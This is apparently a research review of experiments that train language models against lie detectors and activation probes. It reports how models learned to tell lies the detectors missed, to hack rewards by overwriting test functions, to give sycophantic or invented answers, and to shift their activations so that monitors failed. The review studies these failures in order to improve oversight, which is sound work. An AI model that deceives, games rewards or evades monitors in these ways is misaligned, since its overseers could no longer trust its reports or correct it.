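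When the detector catches 70% of the lies in the DolusChat dataset, the average reward for those lies is −0.1, yet GRPO models trained at about that detection rate lied most of the time. That 70% applies to lies that other models wrote for the dataset, whereas a trained model writes its own. If the detector catches a share q of the model's own lies, lying gets more reward than honesty whenever q is below a third, regardless of t. The deceptive models evaded the detector used in their training almost every time, so q was close to 0 and the average reward for a lie was nearly 2.

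This raises the opposite question of why better detectors led to honesty at all. Even a 95% detector misses some lies, and a model that told only those lies would earn more reward than an honest one. But the model can learn which lies get past the detector only from the reward model, which needs examples. Of the 58,500 deceptive answers in the preference data, a 60% detector misses about 23,400 and a 95% detector misses about 2,900.

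Cundy and Gleave tested this explanation with a more powerful reward model, trained directly on the rewards of 2, 1 and −1. It recognised about 70% of undetected lies when the detector's true positive rate was around 60%, about 35% when the rate was 88%, and almost none when the rate approached 100%. GRPO with this reward model also needed a better detector to produce honest models, which fits the idea that evasion depends on how well the reward model learns the detector's mistakes.

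They doubt that this fully explains the result, because the deception rate changed more sharply than the reward model's accuracy. As the true positive rate fell from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies that the reward model recognised rose only from about 35% to 55%, but deception rose from about 25% to 90%. The reward scheme itself may explain some of this increase. If the reward model gives a lie a probability u of passing, the lie's expected reward is 2u − (1 − u) = 3u − 1, which exceeds the reward of 1 for truth only when u is above two thirds. A small rise in u could therefore move the expected reward for many lies from just below the reward for truth to just above it, and GRPO would then reinforce those lies.

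GRPO is well suited to finding such lies because it samples eight answers to every question, while DPO learns from only one fixed pair per question. Cundy and Gleave suggest that DPO mainly learns how often reviewers prefer lies overall, which by the formula above is about 24% of the time with an 80% detector. One DPO model trained with an 82% detector lied in 15% of its answers.

A strong KL penalty also discouraged lying. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies and a penalty weight (β) below 0.05, around 90% of a GRPO model's answers were undetected lies. Raising β brought deception down towards zero according to the paper, though *Avoiding AI Deception* gives 25% as the lowest figure. β made much less difference with a detector that caught 91% of lies.

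At β = 0.001, a very low setting, the answers all followed one template: a note about responding cautiously, then a vague phrase about initial reports. The reference model would rarely write this, so a larger β penalises the template more heavily. But the penalty favours honesty only because the reference model was fairly honest. It would presumably keep a model just as close to a deceptive reference model.

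### What the evasion looked like

The detector read the original model's activations both when it labeled the training data and when Cundy and Gleave tested the trained models. The lies it missed were therefore semantic evasion, and these results don't show that the trained models hid anything in their own activations.

One of the test questions comes from a visitor to a virtual museum, who asks whether anyone has independently verified a company's environmental achievements. The assistant's instructions reveal that it made the achievements up. The detector gave a truthful answer a score of about 0.00000002 and a plain lie a score of 0.99999. Three answers from a deceptive GRPO model fell in between:

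| What the model's answer claimed | Detector's score |
|---|---|
| Nobody has audited the claims, but they reflect the company's public goals | 0.000002 |
| The goals belong to a verified strategy, so the claims need no independent check | 0.0006 |
| The exhibit uses verified data | 0.12 |

All of these scores are far below 0.999, the threshold at which the detector catches about 80% of the lies in the dataset. But even the lowest is about a hundred times the score of the truthful answer. (That answer was also partly true, so it is a rather mild lie.)

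A larger sample showed a similar pattern. Cundy and Gleave plotted the scores of 100 answers from a GRPO model trained with a 57% detector. Of these, 93 were lies, and almost all scored below the training threshold. Many scored well above the truthful answers in the dataset, so a lower threshold would have caught them but produced more false alarms.

The reward scheme probably explains why these lies weren't better disguised. A lie just below the threshold gets the same label as one far below it, so training doesn't push the score any lower. A penalty proportional to the score would keep pushing it down, and the gap in scores between lies and truthful answers might disappear.

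A developer could exploit the gap by using one threshold for training and a lower one for monitoring, but the lower threshold might cause too many false alarms. Although 85% of answers from the DPO model trained with the 82% detector were truthful, its scores had risen noticeably, so a lower threshold would have flagged many truthful answers.

### Larger models and unfamiliar data

It was unclear whether larger models would make the problem better or worse. Lie detectors become more accurate as models grow, but reward models also learn more from the same number of examples, which could help them identify lies the detectors miss. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, using Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They used a close relative of GRPO and adjusted the KL penalty during training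 so that every model moved about equally far from its reference model.

Undetected deception was less common in larger models. With a detector that caught 99% of the lies in the dataset, it fell from 34% of answers for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters showed the same trend.

Still, 14% is about one answer in seven. A true positive rate above 99% can also mean wrongly flagging many truthful answers, more than 10% of them for the 8-billion-parameter model in Cundy and Gleave's experiments. Some of the remaining deception may also predate the training, because the original model in those experiments often lied.

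Hollinsworth and colleagues also had their probe read the original model's activations. As a check, they retrained the probe on the trained model's activations and found that the rate of undetected deception stayed the same, apart from ordinary variation between runs. So using a fixed copy doesn't seem to have affected their main measurements.

Cundy and Gleave also tried leaving the experts out of preference training and giving every flagged answer a negative reward. Deception did not increase by a statistically significant amount, although the results varied a lot at lower true positive rates. This can spare the experts a lot of work, since in their set-up a detector with an 80% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate would otherwise send them 48,600 answers.

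The disadvantage is that truthful answers now lose reward when the detector wrongly flags them, which gives the reward model more information about how the detector works. Cundy and Gleave suggest this may be why deception rose again in their preliminary test of the scheme when the true positive rate went above 90%.

All these results depend on training the detector on conversations like the ones it will label. Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained detectors on other material, including 612 simple factual statements, and applied them to DolusChat. The false alarm rate rose sharply, sometimes to impractical levels. A developer would therefore need labeled examples of the kind of lie that training might produce, which are hard to collect if such lies are rare.

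### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Cundy and Gleave deliberately rewarded undetected lies more than the truth. Prasad and colleagues ran an experiment without that incentive, using probes to reward a model for retracting or correcting its hallucinations (claims it had made up). Prasad and colleagues all work at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability methods and promotes their use in guiding training. Goodfire presents this experiment as the first demonstration of that approach, so it has an interest in the result.

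Prasad and colleagues gave Gemma-3-12B, a model from Google, about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro then extracted the checkable claims, around 65 per answer, and looked them up on the web. It judged 23% of them to be unsupported. Four probes learned to imitate Gemini's judgements at different stages of the process:

1. The localization probe marks which words belong to a single claim.
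2. The classification probe estimates the probability that Gemma made the claim up. If this is at least 0.7, a new prompt asks Gemma to maintain, retract or correct the claim.
3. The retraction probe grades retractions.
4. The correction probe grades corrections.

The main part of the reward comes from the last two grades. The original Gemma also checks whether each response is readable and specific enough. During training, all four probes read the original Gemma's activations.

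The main result, a 58% fall in hallucinations, comes from the trained model working together with the probes, which also choose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. On its own, the trained model made only 10% fewer unsupported claims, about 15.8 per answer instead of 17.5. Inserting corrections while the model was still writing accounted for another 35 percentage points, because it made fewer mistakes afterwards. The remaining 13 points came from the corrections themselves. Inserting corrections while the untrained Gemma was writing reduced its hallucinations by about 25%.

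When the probes caught a hallucination, the trained model fixed or properly retracted it on its first attempt 52% of the time, compared with about 17% for the original model. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that having Gemini grade everything would have cost about $344,000. In an earlier version, they had Gemma grade its own responses in words instead of using probes, and the trained model hallucinated more.

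The localization and classification probes still worked after training. Together they caught about 62% of hallucinations in the original model's answers and 61% in the trained model's, this time reading each model's own activations. This is reassuring, but the reward never depended on avoiding these two probes, so training put little pressure on the model to evade them.

The probes that supplied the reward are a better test. Prasad and colleagues used them to choose among the trained model's corrections, running them once on the original model's activations and once on the trained model's. In both cases, the chosen responses fixed or retracted about 55% of the hallucinations that the classification probe had detected, so the trained model's activations had evidently not drifted enough to spoil the ranking.

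This comparison can't rule out semantic evasion, since text that fools a probe on the original model could fool it on the trained one too. Gemini's grades improved along with the reward, which is evidence against semantic evasion. But Gemini also provided the labels used to train the probes, so any errors that Gemini and the probes share could go unnoticed. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

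Training taught the model to produce better corrections but not to judge when a correction was needed. When the classification probe flagged a correct claim, the original Gemma stood by it roughly 30% to 40% of the time. The trained model almost never did, because keeping a claim earned no reward. About one flag in eight was wrong, so the trained model regularly gave up correct claims. The 58% figure already takes this into account.

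In a post announcing the work, Prasad and colleagues conclude that changing the model's behaviour was far easier than changing its representations. The experiment can't establish this. Because the probes read a frozen copy, changing the model's representations would not have raised its reward, however easy it was. In their paper, they are more careful and allow that further training might lead to evasion. The training also changed the model's outputs fairly little, with an average KL divergence between the original and trained models below 0.02 per token. A harder test would reward the model for hallucinations that the probes miss, as Cundy and Gleave did with lies.

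## Experiments in which the probe reads the model being trained

When a probe reads the model being trained instead of a frozen copy, representation evasion becomes possible as well as semantic evasion. Wong and colleagues used 670 training runs to study when models evade monitors and what developers can do about it. Several other studies showed that monitors can be defeated, but because that was their main aim, they are a poor guide to what ordinary training would produce.

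Wong and colleagues wanted reward hacking to arise on its own, so they built three tasks with loopholes that Qwen3-4B found without being prompted or fine-tuned to hack. In earlier experiments, researchers had often used prompting or fine-tuning to make a model hack before they tested a monitor, which may affect how well the results carry over to other settings. Wong and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times, with the training data in a different order each time.

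In the programming task, the model can overwrite the function that runs the tests, and the prompt includes that function's name. In the medical task, the model answers questions that patients posted online. Each question ends by suggesting a conclusion, which is wrong half the time. For example, one patient asks whether smoking strengthens the gums. Matching the physician's reply earns 1 point, but a wrong answer that agrees with the patient earns half a point. In the third task, the model writes short biographies and earns points for the number of facts, the share that are true and the quality of the writing. The number of facts counts double, which creates a loophole. Without a monitor, the model learned to fill its biographies with invented dates and places, and its correctness score fell from 0.23 to 0.11.

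Most of the detailed results come from the programming task, where the probe was a small neural network that processed each token of an answer and combined the results into one score. Wong and colleagues first tried simpler probes that averaged the activations or read only the last token, but their scores depended so heavily on answer length that the model easily evaded these probes. They trained the final probe on datasets about lying, sycophancy and deliberate underperformance, with no examples from the programming task. Its AUROC on hacks from that task was 0.84. At the threshold they used in training, it caught 51% of these hacks and flagged about 10% of the other answers.

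A flagged answer lost 3 points, the same number it earned for passing the tests. Most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the trained models solved slightly fewer problems than the original model.

### The text changes before the activations

To find out how the hacks escaped detection, Wong and colleagues compared the probe's scores on the trained model and the original model. Suppose a hack scores 0.60 on the original model and 0.36 on the trained one. The threshold was 0.48, so the probe would have caught this hack if it had read a frozen copy of the original model. The drift of −0.24 is representation evasion. If the hack had scored 0.36 on both models, the evasion would have been purely semantic.

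The two kinds of evasion appeared in the same order in every run with a probe penalty. The model first learned to write hacks that the probe would have missed from the start. The activations shifted only after hacking had become the dominant behaviour. The average drift was −0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.37 to −0.12. Both kinds of evasion are present at the end of training, so a researcher who tests only the finished model can't tell which came first.

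This order fits the policy-gradient argument, since a penalty in the reward directly favours texts that score low but does not directly favour lowering the score of a given text. Semantic evasion was also easy here because the probe initially missed about half of the hacks, so training could reinforce the many it did not flag.

The later shift in the activations is more surprising. Wong and colleagues say it contradicts earlier work by Taufeeque and colleagues, and that an ordinary penalty in the reward is enough to cause representation evasion. But activations can also shift without any penalty. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the score of a probe fitted to the original model fell steadily from 0.864 to 0.714 as GRPO trained the model on a coding reward. Even the score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792.

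Two findings suggest that the drift in Wong and colleagues' runs was more than a side effect of this kind. They had trained probes on the same data at five of the model's 36 layers, but penalised only the one at layer 22. The drift was large at layer 22, smaller at layer 18 and absent at layer 9, and at layers 27 and 35 it was slightly positive. A general side effect would probably not concentrate at the penalised layer. The drift also disappeared when they dropped flagged answers from training instead of penalising them, even though some of those runs still ended in hacking. (The pattern across layers also counts somewhat against the guess that evasion learned from a reward will work against many probes at once.)

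A better probe prevented hacking but not drift. Wong and colleagues trained this probe on hacks from the programming task itself, collected from three earlier runs without a monitor, and its AUROC was 0.983. When they repeated those three runs with a penalty from the probe, no run ended in hacking and the average drift was 0.0. In seven runs with the data in a new order, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the drift was −0.32, at least as large as with the weaker probe.

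They take this to mean that a probe must target very specific representations to prevent evasion completely. It isn't clear why the order of the training problems would matter so much, and the figure of 0.0 comes from only three runs. In any case, few developers could afford to run the training once to collect hacks and then repeat it with the problems in the same order.

In one run, the activations drifted even though the model never hacked. The penalty came from the original probe with a lower threshold, which flagged about 60% of answers early in training. All of these were false alarms, and the model lost 3 points for each. Over 400 steps, the drift reached −0.2 and the false alarms almost stopped. But when Wong and colleagues tested the probe on hacks that other models had written, it caught only 48% of them, compared with 89% before the run.

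The developer would see a run with no hacks and hardly any alarms, and would have no reason to suspect that the probe would now miss half of any later hacks. This drop in detection is not obfuscation, since there was no bad behaviour to hide.

### When hacking pays despite the penalty

A penalty can also fail without any evasion, simply because hacking still pays. Let s be the share of problems the model can solve honestly, t the share of hacks the monitor catches, and f the share of honest attempts it wrongly flags. Let k be the size of the penalty as a multiple of the 3 points for passing the tests. Code that compiles earns another 0.5 points. The average rewards are then

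hack: 3.5 − 3kt

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3kf

and honest attempts earn more if

k · (t − f) > 1 − s

When hacking began to rise sharply, the model could solve about 35% of the problems, so the left-hand side had to exceed 0.65. With k = 1, the original probe gives 0.51 − 0.10 = 0.41. Hacking therefore had a higher expected reward than honest attempts even before the model had learned to evade the probe. The probe trained on hacks from the task gives about 0.87, which fits its success at preventing them. This calculation is only a rough guide, because GRPO compares answers within a group rather than using overall averages.

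Wong and colleagues make the same kind of calculation for a simulated monitor. They simulated it by flipping some of the correct labels at random, so its mistakes had no pattern the model could exploit. When the monitor is 90% accurate, a hack earns 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt earns about 1.25.

A simulated monitor with 70% accuracy catches 70% of hacks and flags 30% of honest attempts, a difference of 0.40. The probe's difference was almost the same, at 0.41, and its overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 76%. Yet the simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate, and the models trained with them solved at least as many problems. The main difference is that the simulated monitors make random errors, which a model can't learn to exploit. Wong and colleagues conclude that whether a monitor's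 errors follow a pattern matters more than its accuracy before training.

The judge models in their experiments, which read only the text, made exploitable errors of this kind. When a judge supplied the penalty, the share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labeled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Each of these features changed the judge's accuracy only slightly. Four judges performed similarly before training, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during it.

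### Stronger penalties and dropped answers

If a model still earns more reward by hacking under a weak penalty, a developer might try a stronger one. Wong and colleagues tested penalties of half, one and two times the reward for passing the tests, and varied the threshold and the way they applied the score. To compare these set-ups, they divided the average penalty by the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps, before hacking emerged.

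Runs in which the penalty made up more of the reward were less likely to end in hacking (r = −0.65) and tended to show more negative drift (r = −0.24). The penalty's share of the reward accounts for only about 6% of the variation in drift, so a developer can't assume that a mild penalty will leave the activations unchanged.

The weakest penalties did nothing to stop hacking. The formula suggests they were too small, since with k = 0.5 the left-hand side can't exceed 0.5 even if the monitor is perfect. The models in these runs could start hacking without first evading the monitor, because they could tolerate an occasional penalty.

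The strongest penalties also made some runs collapse into useless answers, such as a program that prints "Hello, world!". This happened in four runs in ten when the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had a weight of two. When nearly every answer loses points, one that makes no attempt at the problem but avoids the penalty can score higher than the rest of its group, so GRPO reinforces it.

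Even these answers relied on a change in the activations to get a low probe score. One of them just returned its input and scored 0.03. The drift for that answer was −0.65, so it would have scored about 0.68 on the original model. Wong and colleagues count such collapses as a form of evasion and include them in the number of runs they report as ending in hacking.

At the extreme, the probe's score is the whole reward. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a very small model this way on arithmetic puzzles, using a probe that estimated whether its answer was correct (*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project at Stanford). The probe's score rose to 0.99 while the model's accuracy fell from 57% to 32%.

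In Wong and colleagues' runs, screening (dropping flagged answers) worked better against drift, presumably because the remaining answers were rewarded only for the task and not for a lower probe score. But the models still learned to write hacks that the probe missed, and under screening these hacks kept their full reward.

Screening can fail even when it catches every hack. When Wong and colleagues used the correct labels to drop every hack, four runs in ten still ended in hacking. They had defined a hack as an answer that overwrites the test function without solving the problem. Some answers overwrote the function and also solved the problem, so they stayed in the training data and made overwriting more common. A penalty would have lowered the reward for hacks, but screening only removes them from the training data.

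Easier problems also reduced hacking. Without a monitor, every run on the standard problems ended in hacking, but only 60% of runs on an easier set did, and the hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Wong and colleagues think that more frequent rewards for correct solutions hinder the model from learning the hack. With a monitor, a larger s also lowers the threshold in the formula.

### Medical advice and biographies

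They then applied these lessons to the other two tasks. For the probes, they lowered the threshold, replaced hard examples with easier ones, and used screening instead of a penalty.

In the medical task, the first version of the intervention had no effect on how often the model endorsed a patient's wrong suggestion. The improved version reduced the rate by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole, and the share of correct answers fell by only 1.2 points. The probe was poor, with an AUROC of 0.65. At its new threshold, it flagged 75% of the sycophantic answers in a test set, but also 48% of the others. A developer may therefore be able to use a crude probe if discarding many good answers is acceptable.

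The same approach achieved little for the biographies, where the improved version reduced hallucination by only 9 points. Screening and the easier examples seem to have made the results slightly worse. The probe caught 68% of the hallucinations in its own training data, but only about 30% of those that appeared as the model learned to hack. A judge model did far better. With a lower threshold and a more capable judge, the hallucination rate fell by 86.2 points, which suppressed the hacking entirely. The two probes had almost identical AUROCs (0.65 and 0.68), so a developer could not have used AUROC to predict which one would work.

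These results all come from one model with 4 billion parameters, which answered without a chain of thought (written reasoning before the answer). Wong and colleagues expect that larger models may behave in more sophisticated ways. They chose loopholes that software could check, but a developer often won't know what to look for. Every run used a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), so the experiments don't show whether a stronger penalty would have reduced either kind of evasion.

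### Gradients through the probe

None of the runs above sent a gradient through the probe. Wehner and Fritz did this in their experiments on toxic comments, and compared it with preference pairs that a probe had chosen. They measured the AUROC of the probes used in training, of two held-out probes that played no part in it, and of two new probes fitted to the trained model:

| How they trained Gemma-3-1B | Toxic answers | Training probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
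|---|---|---|---|---|
| On toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| On toxic comments, one probe in the loss | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| On toxic comments, ten probes in the loss | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| On pairs chosen by a text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| On pairs chosen by one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| On pairs chosen by ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

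The original model gave toxic answers about 22% of the time, so preference training made it less toxic. But the preference pairs came from the original model, and only the runs with a probe in the loss test what happens when the probe reads the model being trained.

Wehner and Fritz suggest that the AUROCs fell so little in those runs because the penalty lowered the scores of both toxic and harmless answers without changing their order. This would not change the AUROC, but a monitor would miss more toxic answers until someone adjusted its threshold.

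It is also unclear how much pressure the penalty applied. Wehner and Fritz raised its weight from 1 to as much as 1,000, but the toxicity rate did not decline steadily, possibly because they trained the probe on the model's own replies but penalised the model's activations on other people's comments. The table is weak evidence that gradients through a probe are harmless, because it reports one run per condition on a model of 1 billion parameters. For the same reason, it is weak evidence for the paper's main conclusion that preference pairs chosen by a probe keep toxicity easier to detect.

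*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a more demanding test. The model wrote its own answers, and the loss pushed the activations of every token to the harmless side of the probe's boundary. A KL term kept the model's behaviour on ordinary requests close to the original. The researchers used a version of Llama 3 8B modified to remove its tendency to refuse, and a Mistral model that lacked that tendency.

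With a fixed probe, the penalty fell to zero, but the models kept complying with harmful requests, and their harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models evaded the probe even though nothing in the loss rewarded harmful answers. As in the two-coordinate example, moving the activations across the boundary was enough to lower the loss, and gradient descent reached that solution first.

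Harmful compliance fell sharply when the researchers instead updated the probe after every training step, using the model's current activations on the same labeled texts. If the first coordinate no longer separates harmful from harmless answers, an updated probe gives more weight to the second, and the penalty then applies to that one too.

The researchers also used updated probes to make Qwen3-14B more honest. They measured honesty on 100 questions from MASK, a test that pressures a model to lie and checks whether its answer contradicts its stated beliefs. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe at each of 16 layers, and to 0.75 with several per layer. New probes could still detect dishonesty afterwards. The scores may be somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same 100 questions to choose which checkpoint to report.

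The models' harmless answers were almost never open refusals. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model said that a "bomb" is an especially tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers, particularly Mistral's, broke down into disrupted text. The probe penalised harmful activations, but nothing in the loss specified what a good answer was.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) directly compares the routes by which a probe's score can enter training. The study trained Qwen3.5-9B on number puzzles with GRPO, refitted the probe during training, and measured the cosine between its new and original directions (1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular). After 150 updates, the cosine was 0.53 when gradients passed through the probe and between 0.65 and 0.75 in the other runs. The activations changed least when the score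 entered through the reward, whether the probe read the model being trained or a frozen copy.

So gradients through the probe seem to change the activations more than rewards do, although the same coefficient doesn't apply equal pressure in the loss and in the reward. The cosines alone don't show how many hacks the original probe would now miss, because probes can evidently point in quite different directions and still detect the same property. Wehner and Fritz trained ten toxicity probes on different samples of the same data, before applying any penalty, and found an average cosine of only 0.25 between them.

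## What a silent probe shows about the information behind it

Suppose a probe flagged most of a model's lies before training and flags hardly any afterwards. The model may have stopped lying. Training may also have removed the information that the probe read, or moved it somewhere this probe doesn't look. Or perhaps the probe never measured lying, only something that used to go along with it. The score is low in all four cases, so a researcher needs other tests to tell them apart:

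| What may have happened | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The behaviour stopped | Compare the model's answers with a record of the facts that doesn't depend on the probe |
| Training removed the information | Retrain a probe on the trained model's activations, at several layers. It should fail at all of them |
| Training moved the information | A retrained probe should succeed, and the old probe should still flag the same text when it reads the original model |
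| The probe measured something else | Fit a probe on cases where the candidate properties differ, and see whether the result changes |

More than one of these can be true, as in the runs of Wong and colleagues, where both kinds of evasion occurred.

Even if a retrained linear probe fails at every layer, another kind of classifier might succeed. Suppose honest answers have activations of (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and deceptive answers have (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), and no linear probe can rank them better than chance. But the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every honest answer and −1 for every deceptive one. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* found a similar pattern in an image model that classified birds, where two methods for erasing a concept from the activations made linear probes fail but could leave information that a classifier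 using products of coordinates recovered.

Such cases seem to be the exception. In most of that study's settings, a retrained linear probe was enough to recover the concept, as it was for toxicity in Wehner and Fritz's experiments. The original probe also remained largely reliable as long as no gradient passed through its score.

### An ally, a rival and a secret bit

Jayabahu studied how a probe can appear to measure truth, pass the usual checks and still measure something else. He built a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the correct bit and tell a rival the opposite.

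In one trial, the prompt gives the value of an access flag as 1. The user claims to be an ally and asks for the value in a code where L means 0 and K means 1. The matching trial differs only in that the user claims to be a rival. Jayabahu drew new letters for every trial, so no letter always stood for the same value.

| | Ally trial | Rival trial |
|---|---|---|
| Secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Answer the game prescribes | 1 | 0 |
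| Letter for that answer | K | L |

A developer who has never caught a model lying can fit a truth probe only on honest cases, which here are the ally trials. In the ally trial above, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are both 1, and if the flag were 0, both would be 0. So every ally trial gets the same label whether the developer wants to predict the truth or the prescribed answer. The activations are also the same, so the fitting procedure returns the same weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. The ally trials therefore can't show which of the two properties the probe measures.

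On rival trials the two properties are opposites. Take the rival trial above, where the flag is 1, and another in which it is 0, and suppose the probe scores them 0.2 and 0.9. As a truth probe it has ranked them wrongly, because the trial with the true value of 1 has the lower score. As a prescribed-answer probe it has ranked them correctly, because the model should tell the rival "1" when the flag is 0. Every pair of rival trials with different bits is a success under one label and a failure under the other, and a tie counts as half under both. Therefore

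AUROC for truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

A truth AUROC near 0 on rival trials is the same result as a prescribed-answer AUROC near 1. This follows from the labels, whatever the model does.

Jayabahu then used reinforcement learning to teach Gemma-2-9B the game. Afterwards the model lied in every rival trial he evaluated and told allies the truth at least 99.8% of the time. A truth probe fitted on ally trials had a mean AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer, over three training runs. But a probe fitted on ally and rival trials together, with the secret bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations in all three runs, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

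At layer 32 of 42, this probe's direction was roughly 57 degrees from the ally-fitted probe's. It is therefore not just the ally-fitted probe with its sign reversed, which would be 180 degrees away.

The ally-fitted probe also worked at earlier layers. In one of the three runs, it still ranked the rival trials correctly at layer 16, but its score fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and was 0.000 from layer 29 onwards. Later layers may mostly carry what the model is about to say, but Jayabahu can't test this on a model that never makes a mistake, because its actual answer always matches the prescribed one. Reading a middle layer would have avoided the problem in this game, but a developer without labeled lies wouldn't know which layer to choose. In one Llama-3.1-8B model, only layers 10 to 13 of 32 gave a perfect ranking.

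### When the lying rate misleads

A model that lies to rivals about half the time has not necessarily begun learning to deceive. Under the same training, another Llama-3.1-8B model lied in 46.5% of rival trials. When Jayabahu split these trials by the secret bit, he found that the model had told every rival the bit was 1, which was wrong about half the time. A Mistral model told every rival the bit was 0. The ally-fitted probes did not reverse on these models, scoring 0.815 and 0.969.

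The rewards may have contributed to these failures. With allies, a model gained 1 point for telling the truth and lost 1 for lying. With rivals, it gained 1.5 points for lying and lost 2 for telling the truth. A model that lied to everyone therefore gained 0.25 points on average, and Qwen2.5-14B ended up doing that. After Jayabahu changed the rewards so that indiscriminate lying lost points, Qwen learned the game, and its probes showed the same contrast as Gemma's, scoring 0.023 when fitted on ally trials and 1.000 when fitted on both ally and rival trials.

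The lying rate doesn't reliably predict when a probe will reverse. A Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, with no reinforcement learning, lied in about 80% of rival trials, and its ally-fitted probe scored 0.015. In three training runs of Llama on a simpler version of the game, the final-layer AUROC stayed at 1.000 until the model was lying to rivals more than 90% of the time, then collapsed within a few checkpoints. A researcher who tested the probe only early in those runs would have found nothing wrong.

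### Frozen and refitted probes

Retraining a probe, the standard test for information that has moved, can also mislead. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 different instructions about rivals, ranging from a hint that revealing the value might be unwise to an order to lie without exception. The model's weights were the same throughout. He fitted a new truth probe on the ally trials for each instruction and compared it with a frozen probe, which he had fitted once, under a reference instruction, and then left unchanged. (A frozen probe is different from a frozen copy of the model. Here the probe's weights stay fixed while the activations it reads may change.)

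The refitted probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, so the wording of the prompt seemed to invert the model's representation of truth. The frozen probe's AUROCs ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000 across the other 14 instructions. The gap was largest under the strictest order to lie, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same trials. Both probes were perfect on held-out ally trials, the only check available to a developer without labeled lies.

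The activations differed between prompts, but most of the spread came from refitting the probe. With perfect aliasing, many directions can separate the ally trials equally well, and a small change in the data may change the fitted direction to one that ranks rival trials quite differently.

Frozen probes have the opposite weakness, because they can fail when the information is still there. Jayabahu fitted a probe on ally and rival trials of the original game and applied it to a version in which the model had to work out the bit. On one Gemma model, the frozen probe's AUROC fell to 0.282, while a probe refitted on the new version reached 1.000. He recommends reporting results from both kinds of probe and fitting them on deceptive as well as honest cases wherever labeled examples exist.

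### Probes trained on instructions to lie

The common recipe for deception probes, which pairs honest and dishonest instructions, has a related ambiguity. The label records which instruction the model received, but the developer wants to know whether it lied. Jayabahu derives how often the two agree. Let a be the share of trials in which the model lies when told to be honest, and b the share in which it lies when told to lie. If both instructions are equally common, the labels agree at a rate of

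½ · [(1 − a) + b]

Gemma always obeyed his default pair of instructions, so a = 0, b = 1 and the rate is 1. No probe fitted on those trials can distinguish a lie from an instruction to lie. For Llama, a = 0.118 and b = 0.688, so the rate is 0.785. The remaining 21.5% of trials could show which of the two the probe tracks, if there are enough of them.

Jayabahu tried this on Gemma with five wordings of the instructions. He fitted a probe on four of them and tested it on trials that used the fifth to tell the model to lie. The test was whether the probe scored actual lies higher than answers in which the model had disobeyed. Only two of the five wordings had enough trials of both kinds. At the final layer, the AUROC was 0.607 for one and 0.080 for the other. Both probes were much better at detecting which instruction was present, with AUROCs of 0.942 and 0.867, so a good score on that task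 is little evidence that a probe detects lies.

He ran this on his own game and did not reproduce the published deception probes or use their data. The published probes transferred well to scenarios they weren't trained on, so they can't be tracking only the wording of an instruction.

### From a stated bit to an inferred one

The probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000, but this may not show what the model believes. The prompt states the secret bit, so the probe might be reading a retained copy of it. Jayabahu calls this the most important limitation of the result. An overseer usually wants to know about facts that a model has worked out for itself.

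He therefore wrote prompts that leave the bit for the model to infer. In one, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the overflow bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q, so the bit is 0. Replacing "fewer" with "more" or swapping the numbers would change it to 1, so the model needs both the numbers and the rule to get the bit.

On an instructed Gemma model, a probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. In the original game, it could read the stated bit by layer 4. The delay suggests the probe wasn't reading a bit copied from the prompt. Both the order of the numbers and the direction of the rule were perfectly readable at layers 8 and 16, where the probe for the bit still failed, so a linear probe apparently couldn't do the comparison by itself. A probe fitted on two of the four prompt templates also worked on the other two, with AUROCs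 of 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28 on.

One control experiment shows that a probe can learn a substitute for the truth. Jayabahu fitted a probe on prompts that all used the "greater than" rule, where the bit depends only on which number is larger. It worked almost perfectly on new prompts with the same rule. When he reversed the rule, its AUROC fell to 0.000 at layers 16 and 20, because the probe had learned the order of the numbers instead of the bit. A new probe fitted on the reversed prompts scored 1.000 from layer 16.

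But the Gemma model lied unreliably in this version, answering only 73% of ally trials correctly and giving false answers in 55% of rival trials. Jayabahu tried three times, across two model families, to train a model by reinforcement learning to tell allies an inferred bit and lie about it to rivals. All three attempts failed, and one ended with rewards that matched lying to everyone. So nobody has yet shown, in this game, a model that lies reliably about something it had to infer while the probe is reversed and the truth is still recoverable. The failures may be due more to the rewards and training settings than to how models represent truth.

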